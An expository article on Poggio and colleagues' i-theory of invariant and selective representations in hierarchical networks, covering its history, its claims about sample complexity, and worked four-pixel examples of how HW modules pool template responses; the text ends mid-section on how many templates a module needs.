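# I-theory: invariant and selective representations in hierarchical networks, and how far they explain deep learning

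## What i-theory claims and where it came from

I-theory is a mathematical account of how a layered network, in a brain or computer, can learn to recognise objects from very few examples. Tomaso Poggio, Fabio Anselmi, Lorenzo Rosasco, Joel Leibo and colleagues at MIT and the Italian Institute of Technology developed it from 2011 on. They proposed that each layer stores some patterns together with their shifted, rotated or rescaled versions, compares every incoming image with all of them, and keeps only summary numbers such as the average or the largest match. These numbers stay the same when the object moves, and with enough stored patterns they still differ from one object to the next. They offered this as an explanation of both the visual cortex and convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s.

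I-theory tries to solve the problem that one object can produce many different images. In the 2015 lecture *iTheory*, Poggio gave the example of a face, whose pixels look quite different from closer up or in other light, and said that changes of position, size, lighting and viewpoint can turn one object into thousands of images. People can cope with these changes after seeing a new face once, but machine learning systems of the time needed many labelled examples, which are images paired with the right answer. *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues, 2014) presented the work as a way to reduce that number, possibly to one. Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Unlabelled examples are just images, which a child gets by looking around.

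### Images, templates and pooling

A computer stores a grey-scale image as a vector, a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. An image of four pixels in a row might be (1, 2, 0, 0). The dot product measures how well an image matches another pattern of the same size by multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the products. With the pattern (3, 1, 0, 0), it is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. A stored pattern used for such comparisons is called a template.

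A uniformly bright image (9, 9, 9, 9) scores 36 against this template, while the template scores only 10 against itself. Anselmi and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the mean from each pattern and rescaling it to unit length before comparing. The example here skips that step to keep the arithmetic in whole numbers.

The pattern can slide along the row, with any pixel that falls off the right end coming back on the left. There are four such shifts, counting the shift by zero. Two shifts in a row make another shift, and for every shift there is one that undoes it. A set of transformations with these properties is a group. The shifts turn (1, 2, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 2, 0), (0, 0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 0, 1), and the original and these three images form its orbit. Rotations of a picture in its own plane also form a group. Turning a head from front to profile is not a group transformation of the image,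 because a frontal photograph lacks the pixels needed to make the profile. I-theory offers only approximate guarantees for such changes.

Here is what happens when three images meet the template (3, 1, 0, 0) and its three shifted copies:

| Image | Template | Shifted by 1 | Shifted by 2 | Shifted by 3 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0, 0) | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 1, 2, 0), the same pattern one step along | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
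| (2, 1, 0, 0), the mirror image | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The top two rows contain the same four numbers in a different order, so any summary that ignores order is the same for both. Combining many responses into one number like this is called pooling. A representation is invariant if it gives an image and its transformed versions the same value, as the average and the maximum both do.

The mirror image is not in the orbit of the first pattern, since no shift turns one into the other. The maximum separates the two, but the plain average does not, because for these wrap-around shifts it depends only on total brightness and so carries almost no information about the pattern. A representation is selective if it gives two images the same value only when one is a transformed version of the other. Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a system that gives every image the same output is invariant,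 but it is hard to be both invariant and selective.

The theory's basic unit, the HW module, therefore usually applies a nonlinearity, such as a threshold, to each match before pooling. The module is named after the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. Its matches are the dot products of the image with all transformed versions of a template. The vector of pooled outputs, usually from several templates, is the image's signature.

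The system can learn its transformed templates by watching objects move. In the lecture, Poggio imagined a baby in a cradle turning a toy bicycle while its brain stores eight frames of the resulting movie. When a fish comes into view years later, the system takes the dot product of the fish with each frame and gets eight numbers. If the fish then appears at another of those eight angles, the same eight numbers come out in a different order, although the system has never seen a fish rotate. This learning is unsupervised, since the frames' closeness in time is enough to show that they belong together and nobody has to label them. The templates can be unrelated to the objects the system later recognises.

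A convolutional network does something very similar for shifts. It slides a small template, called a filter, across the image, which amounts to comparing the image with every shifted copy of that template. Yamins and DiCarlo (2016), in *Using goal-driven deep learning models to understand sensory cortex*, described this step as dot products between local patches and a set of templates, followed by a nonlinearity. Many such networks then pool over neighbouring positions and pass the result to the next layer as if it were a new image. The filters have a different origin, though. They usually come from training on labelled examples, in which an algorithm gradually adjusts them to reduce the network's errors.

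### From Hubel and Wiesel to HMAX

The pairing of matching and pooling came from neuroscience. Around 1960, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. In V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, they found simple cells and complex cells. Each simple cell responds to a line or edge of one orientation at one place. Complex cells also prefer one orientation but tolerate changes of position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell combines the outputs of simple cells that respond to the same orientation at different positions.

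In *Deep Learning*, Poggio (2016) traced what followed. The first quantitative model was Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980, which repeated the simple-complex motif over several layers. It had the convolution, pooling and nonlinear units of later networks, but Fukushima did not train it by correcting its errors on labelled examples. Some researchers then pursued performance, including Yann LeCun, whose convolutional network LeNet grew out of work on handwritten postal codes in 1989. Others wanted to model the ventral stream, the chain of cortical areas from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex that neuroscientists believe underlies object recognition.

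HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Poggio published in 1999, belongs to the second line. Its first layer has oriented filters at many positions, as in simple cells. The second layer pools filters of the same orientation by taking their maximum response. A third layer responds to combinations of lines, and a fourth pools again. Most of the model's tolerance to shifts and changes of size is built in by hand.

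Riesenhuber and Poggio built HMAX to reproduce the recorded properties of neurons, and Poggio has said that at first he did not expect this kind of architecture to work for recognition. But when the task was to judge whether a briefly shown photograph contained an animal, a later version of the model scored 82%, against 80% for humans. In his lecture slides, *i-theory*, Poggio (2015) then asked why such networks do so well, writing "Models are not enough… we need a theory!"

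I-theory began as an explanation of systems that already existed. Anselmi and colleagues named HMAX's performance as the main empirical support for the theory, and also wrote that HMAX and similar models had inspired it. Good scores for HMAX show that the architecture works, but they are weak evidence that invariance is the reason. The theory goes beyond HMAX in having networks learn transformations from observation, including ones that nobody knows how to wire in, such as changes of facial expression.

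### Versions and names

The theory has gone through many versions. Poggio posted the first, *The Computational Magic of the Ventral Stream*, on the preprint server Nature Precedings on 20 July 2011. Its abstract opens with "I conjecture". In version 3.0 of the paper, an MIT technical report from December 2012, Poggio, Mutch and colleagues (2012) noted that some earlier results had been partly wrong, including the hierarchy of different types of invariance. It is therefore worth checking the 2011 text against a later version before citing it.

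In April 2013 the group released a long paper titled "Magic Materials". That November they posted the preprint that became the standard statement of the theory. MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines reissued the preprint as its first memo in March 2014.

In these years the theory was called M-theory. That is the title of a set of slides from October 2013, *M theory* (2013), and *Computational role of eccentricity dependent cortical magnification* (Poggio, Mutch and Isik, 2014) still used the name in June 2014, alternating with "the magic theory". By November 2014, *Representation Learning in Sensory Cortex* (Anselmi and Poggio, 2014) used the name i-theory. The M very probably stood for magic, given the early titles, and the i presumably stands for invariance. The old name also belongs to a famous theory in physics, which may be why it was dropped. The 2015 slides still mention "magic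 HW modules", and some reference works still list the theory as M-theory.

Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2016) then made the central claims more precise and defined selectivity more rigorously in *On invariance and selectivity in representation learning*, first posted in 2015. Poggio and Anselmi (2016) collected the theory in a short book, *Visual Cortex and Deep Networks*. In 2022, IEEE Access published a restatement, *Representation Learning in Sensory Cortex* (Anselmi and Poggio, 2022), which reuses the title of the 2014 memo and much of its text.

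### Four claims under one name

People who cite i-theory may mean any of four things:

1. An invariant representation reduces the number of labelled examples that a learner needs.
2. HW modules compute a signature that is both invariant and selective.
3. The visual cortex computes such signatures, and this is a main purpose of the ventral stream.
4. Trained deep networks are hierarchies of HW modules, and they minimise memory.

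Claims 1 and 2 are largely mathematical and would still hold if the cortex did something else entirely. Claims 3 and 4 are about brains and trained networks, so a mathematical proof can't settle them.

The claim about labelled examples is a theorem for one case and a conjecture beyond it. Anselmi and colleagues proved it for objects that shift within a larger window, and described the general statement as a conjecture. I-theory also assumes that transformations account for most of the difficulty in recognising real objects, which a proof about shifts cannot establish. In 2014 Anselmi and Poggio wrote, citing earlier theoretical work, that viewpoint and illumination often cause "almost all the complexity" of recognition tasks. In the 2022 version they softened this to "a significant portion".

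The claim about HW modules is the best established of the four. For a group such as rotations in the image plane, both invariance and selectivity have been proved. Selectivity holds up to a chosen precision and with high probability, and the number of templates a module needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of images it must distinguish. The proofs require the module to have stored the whole set of transformed templates, and Poggio and colleagues pointed out that most of the theorems also assume an object with no clutter around it. For shifts and changes of scale, where a module covers only part of the range, exact invariance needs a further condition on the templates.

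The group has consistently labelled its claim about the cortex a hypothesis. They confine it to roughly the first 100 milliseconds after an image appears, when signals mostly travel forward from V1 to the inferotemporal cortex. Anselmi and Poggio wrote in both versions of their paper that this is not a full theory of vision. Part of the hypothesis's appeal is that a cortical neuron can compute a dot product. Each of its 1,000 to 10,000 synapses weights one input, and the cell body adds up the results. Simple cells could thus hold the frames of the movie, and complex cells could pool them.

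The 2014 abstract causes some confusion because it presents the theorems as showing that invariance implies several properties of the ventral stream. The theorems only establish which templates are best if the goal is invariance. Applying this result to real neurons requires assuming that invariance is the goal of the cortex, which is the hypothesis itself.

I-theory makes two claims about deep networks. The first is that a convolutional layer with pooling has the form of an HW module for shifts. This is true almost by construction, and Anselmi and colleagues counted convolutional networks among the architectures their theory covers. Whether training on labelled images also produces modules for other transformations, such as rotation in depth, is an empirical question. The second claim is the memory conjecture of 2015, which holds that hierarchies of trained HW modules minimise storage while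 computing a selective and invariant representation. It has no general proof.

The group had not even settled why a network should have many layers. Poggio wrote in 2016 that the results about pooling do not explain why several layers should do better than one, and he turned to an argument about functions built from simpler functions. His current account, in the draft *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (Poggio 2026), rests on two principles, neither of which is invariance to image transformations. One is sparse compositionality, which descends from the 2016 argument. The other is genericity, roughly the idea that the functions worth learning have simple structure that can guide training.

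## Why invariance should reduce the number of examples needed

According to I-theory, invariance reduces the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. A classifier that treats a cup in the top left corner of a picture and the same cup in the bottom right as unrelated patterns needs labelled examples of both. If an earlier stage gives both pictures the same representation, one labelled example is enough for both. Calculating the size of this reduction requires some learning theory.

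### Sample complexity and covering numbers

A learning algorithm picks one function from a set of candidates called the hypothesis space. For a linear classifier, the candidates are all possible lists of weights, one per pixel. The classifier takes the dot product of the image with its weights and answers "car" if the result is above a threshold and "airplane" otherwise. Anselmi and colleagues define the sample complexity of a hypothesis space as the number of labelled examples the best algorithm needs to find a function whose error is within ε of the best candidate's, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution of images and labels.

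That number depends on how many candidates there are. Strictly there are infinitely many, but two lists of weights that differ by a hair give nearly the same answers, so only noticeable differences count. The covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the whole space. Cubes make the counting easier than balls: with cubes of side 0.2, a line of length 1 takes 5, a unit square takes 25, and a unit cube in d dimensions takes 5^d. The standard estimate of the sample complexity n is

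n ∝ (1/ε²) × log(N/δ)

The logarithm appears because, roughly speaking, each example rules out a fixed share of the remaining wrong candidates. The logarithm of 5^d is d × log 5, so the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, d.

### The translation theorem

Anselmi and colleagues consider pictures of p by p pixels, each showing one object that fits in a window of k by k pixels, on a background of zero-valued pixels. The object can be anywhere, so a linear classifier needs a weight for each of the p² pixels. If an oracle first moves every object to the centre, only the k² weights of the central window matter, because all the other pixels are always zero. The classifier therefore needs (p/k)² times fewer examples.

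An object two pixels wide in a row of four pixels shows why the dimensions add. At the left end the object gives the vector (a, b, 0, 0), and at the right end it gives (0, 0, a, b). Their dot product is zero, so what a linear classifier learns about its first two weights doesn't help it set the last two.

If the object is k = 20 pixels wide and the picture is p = 100 pixels wide, the uncentred pictures have 10,000 dimensions and the centred ones have 400. The classifier therefore needs about 25 times as many uncentred pictures as centred ones, for example 25,000 instead of 1,000. The object can sit in 81 × 81 = 6,561 positions, but the factor is 25 because neighbouring positions share most of their pixels, and only 25 positions fit side by side without overlapping. In 2014 Anselmi and colleagues also gave the extreme case of a single-pixel object, where the factor equals the number of positions,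 which is 10,000 in this picture.

The group conjectured that similar reasoning works for changes of scale, and stated without proof that it also holds for nonlinear classifiers. They expected small deformations to matter much less, because these add far fewer dimensions than shifts do.

### Whether the comparison proves a gain

The factor of 25 is a ratio of two upper bounds, each of which gives a number of examples that is enough, though fewer might do. If the bound for uncentred pictures is loose, the real saving could be smaller than a factor of 25. For linear classifiers the bound is tight in the worst case, because some distributions of images and labels require a number of examples proportional to the number of pixels. But pictures of one small object on a blank background are a very special distribution, and the argument doesn't show that it is one of the hard ones.

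This gap is difficult to close without assumptions about the data. *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) measures the complexity of a class of two-layer networks by how well they can fit random labels. It proves that building in invariance does not raise this complexity. A reduction by the size of the group would need assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, and the paper makes none.

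A more awkward problem is that the best linear classifier for uncentred pictures may be useless, and sample complexity counts only the examples a learner needs to get close to the best candidate. Suppose that objects wrap around the edges, as in the earlier four-pixel example, and that every shift is equally likely. There is then no reason to weight one pixel more than another, so under squared error and the other usual convex losses, a linear classifier can do no better than one with equal weights everywhere. That classifier measures only total brightness, which is zero for every picture once each picture's mean has been subtracted. It therefore cannot tell a car from an airplane, however many examples the learner sees.

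So centring lets linear learners learn a task they otherwise couldn't. That is a bigger effect than a factor of 25, but it isn't a saving in examples, because we can only count the examples invariance saves for learners that could learn the task without it.

### Cars against airplanes

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a learner of this kind. It stores its training images and gives a new image the label of the stored one it most resembles, so with enough examples it can cover every position and viewpoint. Anselmi and colleagues tried one on pictures of cars and airplanes, which they rendered from 3D computer models of 440 objects. In the rectified version of the task, all pictures had the same position, scale, lighting and viewpoint. In the unrectified version, all of these varied, including rotation around any axis. The classifier compared raw pixels by correlation. They tested it on 74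 randomly chosen images in each of 100 different splits into training and test images.

On the rectified pictures, a single training image of each class was enough for good accuracy. The experiment goes beyond the theorem by including lighting and rotation in depth. Still, the evidence is fairly weak, and the group itself called it only "suggestive". Cars and airplanes have very different outlines, so they are easy to tell apart from one example of each once they are aligned. Raw-pixel correlation is also a very poor way to compare unaligned objects, which makes the unrectified task look harder than it would be for a better learner. The rendering software served as the oracle, and no HW module was used.

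### How much invariant kernels save

The later theorems mostly concern kernel machines, which can learn curved boundaries and so can solve the task with or without built-in invariance. A kernel machine stores its training points, and its output for a new input is a weighted sum of the similarities between the input and those points. The similarity function, or kernel, is often a nonlinear function of the dot product. Averaging the similarity over all transformed versions of the stored point makes the kernel invariant. An HW module with the training images as templates does the same computation, so the theorems bear quite directly on i-theory.

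Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, found that for wrap-around shifts of an image with d pixels, an invariant kernel needs d times fewer examples than an ordinary one. The factor comes from having fewer coefficients to learn. Suppose the function to be learned is a weighted sum of products of two pixels, and d = 30. There are 465 such products, counting squares, and an ordinary learner has to find a coefficient for each. If the function must stay the same under every shift, all products of pixels the same distance apart share one coefficient. Only 16 distances are possible, so there are 16 coefficients to find, about 29 times fewer. In simulations with d = 30, the error of the invariant kernel on a function of this type dropped after a number of examples of order d, compared with d² for the ordinary kernel.

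Invariance can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor that differs from the size of the transformation group. For signals made of d frequencies that can shift by any amount, the group is infinite but the factor is d. For square images of d pixels that shift only sideways, the factor is √d, the image's width in pixels.

Mei and colleagues let the number of pixels grow along with the number of examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) keeps the number of pixels fixed and lets only the examples grow. In this setting the gain approaches the size of the group, and no method can do better in the long run. For shifts the group has d members, so the two results agree. Other groups can be far larger. If 12 pixels form six blocks of two, and each block can shift on its own, there are 2^6 = 64 transformations,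 while two blocks of six give 6^2 = 36. The gain reaches its full size only with enough data, and how much is enough depends on the group. In the simulations, the blocks of two needed more.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved that invariance to a continuous group can lower the dimension of the problem as well as multiply the examples, so the error falls faster as examples are added. For example, a function on the surface of a globe that doesn't change when the globe spins depends only on latitude, so a two-dimensional problem becomes one-dimensional. For a function with two derivatives, the formula in the paper makes the error fall with the number of examples n as n^(−2/3) without invariance and as n^(−4/5) with it. To cut the error tenfold, a learner then needs about 32 times as much data without invariance and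 about 18 times as much with it, so the advantage grows as the required accuracy rises. A finite group leaves the dimension unchanged, and its benefit is equivalent to multiplying the number of examples by the size of the group.

Unlike the translation theorem, these theorems prove that ordinary kernels need more data. But all three assume that the function is exactly invariant. Mei and colleagues and Bietti and colleagues also assume that the data are spread evenly over a sphere (or, for Mei and colleagues, a hypercube). Photographs aren't spread evenly like this, because most of the variation in a photograph lies in a few low spatial frequencies.

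Mei and colleagues tested real images from MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, shifting every digit at random with wrap-around. The invariant kernel needed far fewer examples to reach the same error. When they kept only the 20 strongest frequencies and then gradually added more, the gain at first rose in proportion to the number kept, then levelled off. So the reduction in examples depends on how many dimensions the images actually use, which is also the idea behind the factor of 25.

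They also compared two other ways of using the symmetry. The first is to train an ordinary kernel machine and then average its answers over all shifts of the test image. This yields an invariant function, but they proved that it saves almost no examples, so the invariance has to be in place while the classifier learns. The second is to add every shifted copy of each training image to the training set. Earlier work that they cite had shown that this gives exactly the same result as the invariant kernel but takes more computation. For shifts, then, an invariant representation only saves computation compared with adding the copies. It is more valuable for transformations such as a turning head, where nobody can make the extra copies from one photograph.

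### Networks trained by gradient descent

Unlike kernel machines, networks adjust their features during training. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) compares a small convolutional network, which applies one filter at every position, with a locally connected network, which has the same layout but learns a separate filter for each position. Both were trained to imitate a convolutional network with a single filter, using a fresh example at each step. When the contents of different positions were uncorrelated, the two learning curves were identical except that the locally connected network needed P times as many examples, where P is the number of positions. This is the same factor as in the kernel theorems.

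Neighbouring parts of real images resemble each other, though, and Mori and Weber found that such correlations can shrink the convolutional network's advantage. With noisy labels and equal learning rates, the locally connected network even ended with the lower error. When they tuned each network's learning rate to the length of training, the locally connected network did better early on, but the convolutional one had the lower error in the end.

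Direct measurements of the factor are rare. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained networks to classify points in a ring-shaped region, where the labels alternate in a pattern that repeats n times around the circle. The study compared a network that averaged its outputs over the n matching rotations with an unconstrained network of the same size. Theory predicts that the invariant network's data advantage doubles whenever n doubles. The estimate was a factor of about 2.4 per doubling, but the more cautious confidence interval included no advantage at all, and a rerun on a finer grid was inconclusive. In another rerun, the estimate fell from about 1.9 at a target accuracy of 70% to 1.1 at 85%. Adly calls the study exploratory, and it leaves the factor uncertain. A later section covers whether this effect explains the success of large trained networks.

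### When the label changes along the orbit

All of these gains depend on every image in an orbit having the same label. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so the two digits lie in the same orbit under the full rotation group. An invariant representation is therefore identical for both, and no classifier that uses only this representation can distinguish them. Selectivity does not help, because it only requires different orbits to have different representations. The solution is to make the representation invariant only to small rotations, which leads to the partial invariance treated later.

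Building in the wrong symmetry can be worse than building in none. In Adly's clearest result, a network averaged over the right number of rotations but at the wrong angles, so it mixed points with different labels. It needed more data than the unconstrained network, and its disadvantage grew by a factor of about 1.7 with each doubling of n.

Symmetries in data are often only approximate. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2025) gives the example of medical images, which are only roughly the same when mirrored. A model with exact invariance cannot express the difference. The paper proves that making a function exactly invariant generally requires averaging over a number of transformations proportional to the size of the group, while approximate invariance requires a number proportional to the logarithm of that size. In its illustration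 with 100 rotations, averaging over five chosen at random gives a good approximation. If this carries over to HW modules, a module that tolerates small errors could need far fewer stored templates.

Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, calculated when a nearly correct symmetry stops paying. Their learner has to recover a linear map from one ring of d numbers to another. The true map is a convolution plus a deviation of size b, and the noise has size σ. A convolution is covariant, meaning that when the input shifts, the output shifts with it (machine learning papers usually say equivariant). It has d weights, against d² for an unrestricted map. With n examples, the errors are approximately:

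- Convolution: b² + σ²d/n. The b² is the deviation, which a convolution can never express.
- Unrestricted map: σ²d²/n. It can express everything but has more weights to estimate.

The two are equally accurate at n = σ²d(d − 1)/b². With d = 12, σ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the formula gives 3,300 examples, and the crossover in simulations was at about 3,360. When the deviation b is four times as large, the formula gives 206 and the simulations gave 224. The convolution is more accurate below the crossover, but above it the assumption of symmetry makes it less accurate. Sharing weights among only some of the positions was never the most accurate option unless the deviation had a smaller symmetry of its own.

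This model is far simpler than vision, but it probably helps explain why i-theory aims at learning from one or a few examples. Assuming an imperfect symmetry helps most with so few examples, and a system with millions of labelled images gains less from it.

### What centring leaves untouched

Even a perfect oracle only removes transformations. Anselmi and colleagues distinguish identifying a particular object, such as one person's face, from assigning an object to a category. Transformations are the only difficulty in identification, so one example is enough with an invariant and selective representation, at least when there is no clutter or noise. But members of a category, such as chairs, still differ in their legs, backs and materials when perfectly aligned. A learner needs examples to find out which of these differences matter, and i-theory's argument doesn't establish how many.

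The kernel theorems show that learning can still take an impractical number of examples when the learner uses invariance. Bietti and colleagues show that if a learner can assume only that the function is invariant and changes at a limited rate as the image changes, its error falls as n^(−2/(d+1)). Invariance effectively multiplies n but does not change the exponent. For the centred object, with d = 400 pixels, halving the error takes about 2^200 times as many examples, a number with 61 digits. Multiplying n by 25, or even 10,000, therefore makes no practical difference. Categories are learnable in practice, so they must have much structure beyond this, and Bietti and colleagues suggest that local connections, hierarchy and learned features may be ways to exploit it.

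Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, proposes what that structure might be. A dog consists of a head and limbs, and a head of eyes, nose and mouth, and each part can look several different ways without changing what it is. Petrini calls these interchangeable versions synonyms and treats them as another kind of invariance. In a simplified model of such data, deep networks learned to ignore the choice of synonym layer by layer and avoided the explosion in the number of examples needed, while shallow networks did not. The synonyms do not come from a group acting on the image, so an oracle that centres, rotates and rescales images would not remove them.

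## How one module computes an invariant and selective signature

Invariance reduces the number of labelled examples a classifier needs only if something removes the transformations before the classifier starts to learn. In the experiment with cars and airplanes, the rendering software removed them. In i-theory, the HW module does this, and the theory's central theorems are about what a single module can do.

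The signature μ(I) of an image I is invariant and selective when μ(I) = μ(I′) if and only if I and I′ share an orbit. Invariance is the "if" direction and selectivity is the "only if" direction. Statisticians have long called a function with this property a maximal invariant, as Anselmi and colleagues noted in 2016.

Selectivity alone, like invariance alone, is easy to achieve. A complete copy of the image is selective, because identical copies come from identical images, but it changes whenever the object moves. A signature with both properties must discard only information about the transformation. A shift-invariant signature, for example, carries no information about where an object is. Anselmi and Poggio suggest that a visual system may therefore need a second representation that keeps the discarded information.

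Two four-pixel images illustrate the theorems. I = (1, 1, 0, 0) has two adjacent bright pixels, and I′ = (1, 0, 1, 0) has two bright pixels with a gap between them. The transformations are the four shifts with wrap-around. No shift turns I into I′, so a selective signature must separate them, even though both have two bright and two dark pixels.

### The algorithm

In the 2022 version, Anselmi and Poggio divide the algorithm into a storage stage, which happens once, and a recognition stage, which runs for every new image. Steps 1 and 2 make up the storage stage.

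1. Take a template t and store it together with all its transformed versions gt, one for each transformation g in the group.
2. Do the same for each of K templates.
3. When a new image arrives, take its dot product with every stored pattern.
4. For each template separately, pool the responses into one or more numbers that do not depend on the order of the responses.
5. List the pooled numbers for all K templates. This list is the signature.

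The pooling method in the theorems is a cumulative histogram, which records the share of responses at or below each of several thresholds. In symbols, each number in the signature is

μ(I) = (1/|G|) × Σ η(⟨I, gt⟩)

where |G| is the number of transformations, ⟨I, gt⟩ is the dot product of the image with one transformed template, and the sum runs over the whole group. The nonlinearity η is a step that equals 1 if the response is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. With K templates and H thresholds, the signature has K × H numbers. Here are the results for the two images and two templates:

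| Template | Image | Responses | Average | Average of squares | Maximum | Share at or below 0 | Share at or below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | I | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | I′ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | I | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | I′ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The template (1, 0, 0, 0) reads out one pixel at a time, so any rearrangement of the pixels gives the same set of responses, and no pooling method can separate the two images. The template (1, 1, 0, 0) adds two neighbouring pixels at a time. Its responses to I and I′ have the same average, but the histogram, the average of the squares and the maximum all separate the two images.

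Anselmi and colleagues wrote in 2014 that a module can use the moments of the responses instead of a histogram. The moments are the averages of the responses, of their squares, of their cubes and so on. The second moment corresponds to the "energy model" that neuroscientists use for complex cells. Maximum pooling is a limiting case for responses that are not negative, because the nth root of the average of their nth powers approaches the maximum as n grows. For the responses 2, 1, 0 and 1, this root is 1 for n = 1, 1.22 for n = 2, 1.74 for n = 10 and 1.97 for n = 100. In the group's simulations, a single moment was usually selective enough when several layers of modules were stacked.

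A module that computes every dot product separately needs |G| × d multiplications per template for an image of d pixels. For 10,000 pixels and 10,000 shifts, that is 100 million multiplications. If the shifts wrap around, the fast Fourier transform reduces this to a few million at most. Not every group has such a shortcut, and a group can be too large for a module to store. For example, the group of all permutations of 20 labelled points has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ elements.

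### Why the signature is invariant

Suppose a module had access to every transformed version gI of a new image I, and it applied a measurement to each version and averaged the results. If the object moves, the image becomes hI for some transformation h in the group, and the module averages over the versions ghI instead. As g runs through the whole group, gh also takes each value in the group exactly once, so the average has the same terms in a different order and doesn't change. For continuous groups such as rotations, an integral replaces the sum, and the same argument works with the Haar measure, which for rotations gives equal weight to equal ranges of angle. The argument holds for any measurement, so invariance doesn't depend on the choice of nonlinearity.

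The difficulty is that someone who sees an object once does not see its other versions. The solution is to move the transformation from the image to the template:

⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩

Here g⁻¹ is the transformation that undoes g. Shifting two patterns by the same amount leaves their dot product unchanged, because the same pairs of pixel values are multiplied. So shifting the image one step to the right changes its dot product with the template in the same way as shifting the template one step to the left. With I = (1, 1, 0, 0) and the template (1, 0, 0, 0), the shifted image (0, 1, 1, 0) has dot product 0 with the original template, and the original image has dot product 0 with the shifted template (0, 0, 0, 1).

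The dot products of one template with the unseen versions of the image are therefore the same numbers as the dot products of the template's stored versions with the one image that was seen. This is why a stored "movie" of a toy bicycle transforming can be used to compute the signature of a fish. Anselmi and colleagues call the result "remarkable and almost magical", although it follows from one line of algebra. The computation requires no explicit knowledge of the transformations, such as that they form a group or which stored frame belongs to which angle. The templates can even be random patterns.

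Leibo, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Hubel-Wiesel Modules and the Data Structures of Neural Computation*, define the module more generally, as a set of stored items, a similarity measure and a pooling function that ignores order. A group of such modules, one per class, is a nearest-neighbour classifier if each module stores all the training images of its class and pools by taking the maximum. This classifier is not guaranteed to be invariant, because its stored images need not form complete orbits.

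If a module omits even one frame, its signature is no longer guaranteed to be invariant. Suppose a module stores (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) but not (1, 0, 0, 1). Its maximum response to I is 2. When I shifts to (1, 0, 0, 1), the responses are 1, 0 and 1, so the maximum drops to 1. A module designed to pool over only part of a group needs templates that satisfy the localization condition.

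### Why the signature is selective

The proof of selectivity represents an orbit as a probability distribution, reduces that distribution to its one-dimensional projections, and shows that histograms capture each projection.

If we apply one of the four shifts to I, chosen uniformly at random, we get one of four different images, each with probability 1/4. For I′ we get (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, 1), each with probability 1/2, because a shift by two steps leaves I′ unchanged. Two images share an orbit exactly when these distributions are equal. If one image is a shift of the other, a random shift of either gives the same distribution. Conversely, if the distributions are equal, some image occurs in both. Some shift g turns the first image into this common image, and some shift h turns the second image into it, so applying g and then undoing h turns the first image into the second.

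This distribution is already an invariant and selective signature, but nobody could store it directly. For a 100 × 100 image it has 10,000 dimensions, so a histogram with only two bins per dimension would need 2^10,000 cells.

A 1936 theorem by Harald Cramér and Herman Wold gets around this. Two distributions are equal if they have the same projection onto every direction. Projecting a distribution onto a direction means taking the dot product of each of its points with a fixed vector, here a template. A CT scanner similarly reconstructs a body from X-ray shadows taken at many angles, and Anselmi and colleagues call their construction "tomographic". The theorem follows from Fourier analysis. The Fourier transform of a distribution at any frequency depends only on the projection onto one direction, so all the projections together determine the transform, which in turn determines the distribution.

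In the example, the two orbits have the same projections onto (1, 0, 0, 0). This doesn't prove that the orbits are the same, because the theorem requires the projections to agree in every direction. The projections onto (1, 1, 0, 0) differ, which is enough to prove that the orbits are different.

Each projection is a distribution of single numbers, so the shares of responses at or below every threshold determine it. For I and the template (1, 1, 0, 0), the shares are 1/4 at threshold 0, 3/4 at threshold 1 and 1 at threshold 2, so one response is 0, two are 1 and one is 2. The HW module computes these shares, so with all templates and all thresholds, two images have the same signature if and only if they are in the same orbit.

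Far fewer templates are enough to distinguish a given pair of images. Anselmi and colleagues cite a stronger form of the theorem, which states that a template chosen at random separates two different distributions with probability one. The templates (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) are special because many of their pixels are equal. With a template such as (3, 1, 0, 0), I gives the responses 4, 3, 0 and 1, and I′ gives 3, 1, 3 and 1, so this template alone separates the two images.

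But one template cannot separate all images. The image (1.45, −0.35, 1.05, −0.15) gives the responses 4, 0, 3 and 1 to the same template. These are the responses of I in a different order, yet the image is not a shift of I. Every template fails to separate some pairs of images in this way, so a module needs several templates that do not all fail on the same pairs.

### How many templates a module needs

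The proof uses all possible templates, but a real module has only K. To measure the effect of this limit, Anselmi and colleagues define the distance between two images as the largest gap between their cumulative histograms for each template, averaged over all possible templates. The gap is between 0 and 1, and for I and I′ with the template (1, 1, 0, 0) it is 1/4. The average is zero only if the images share an orbit.

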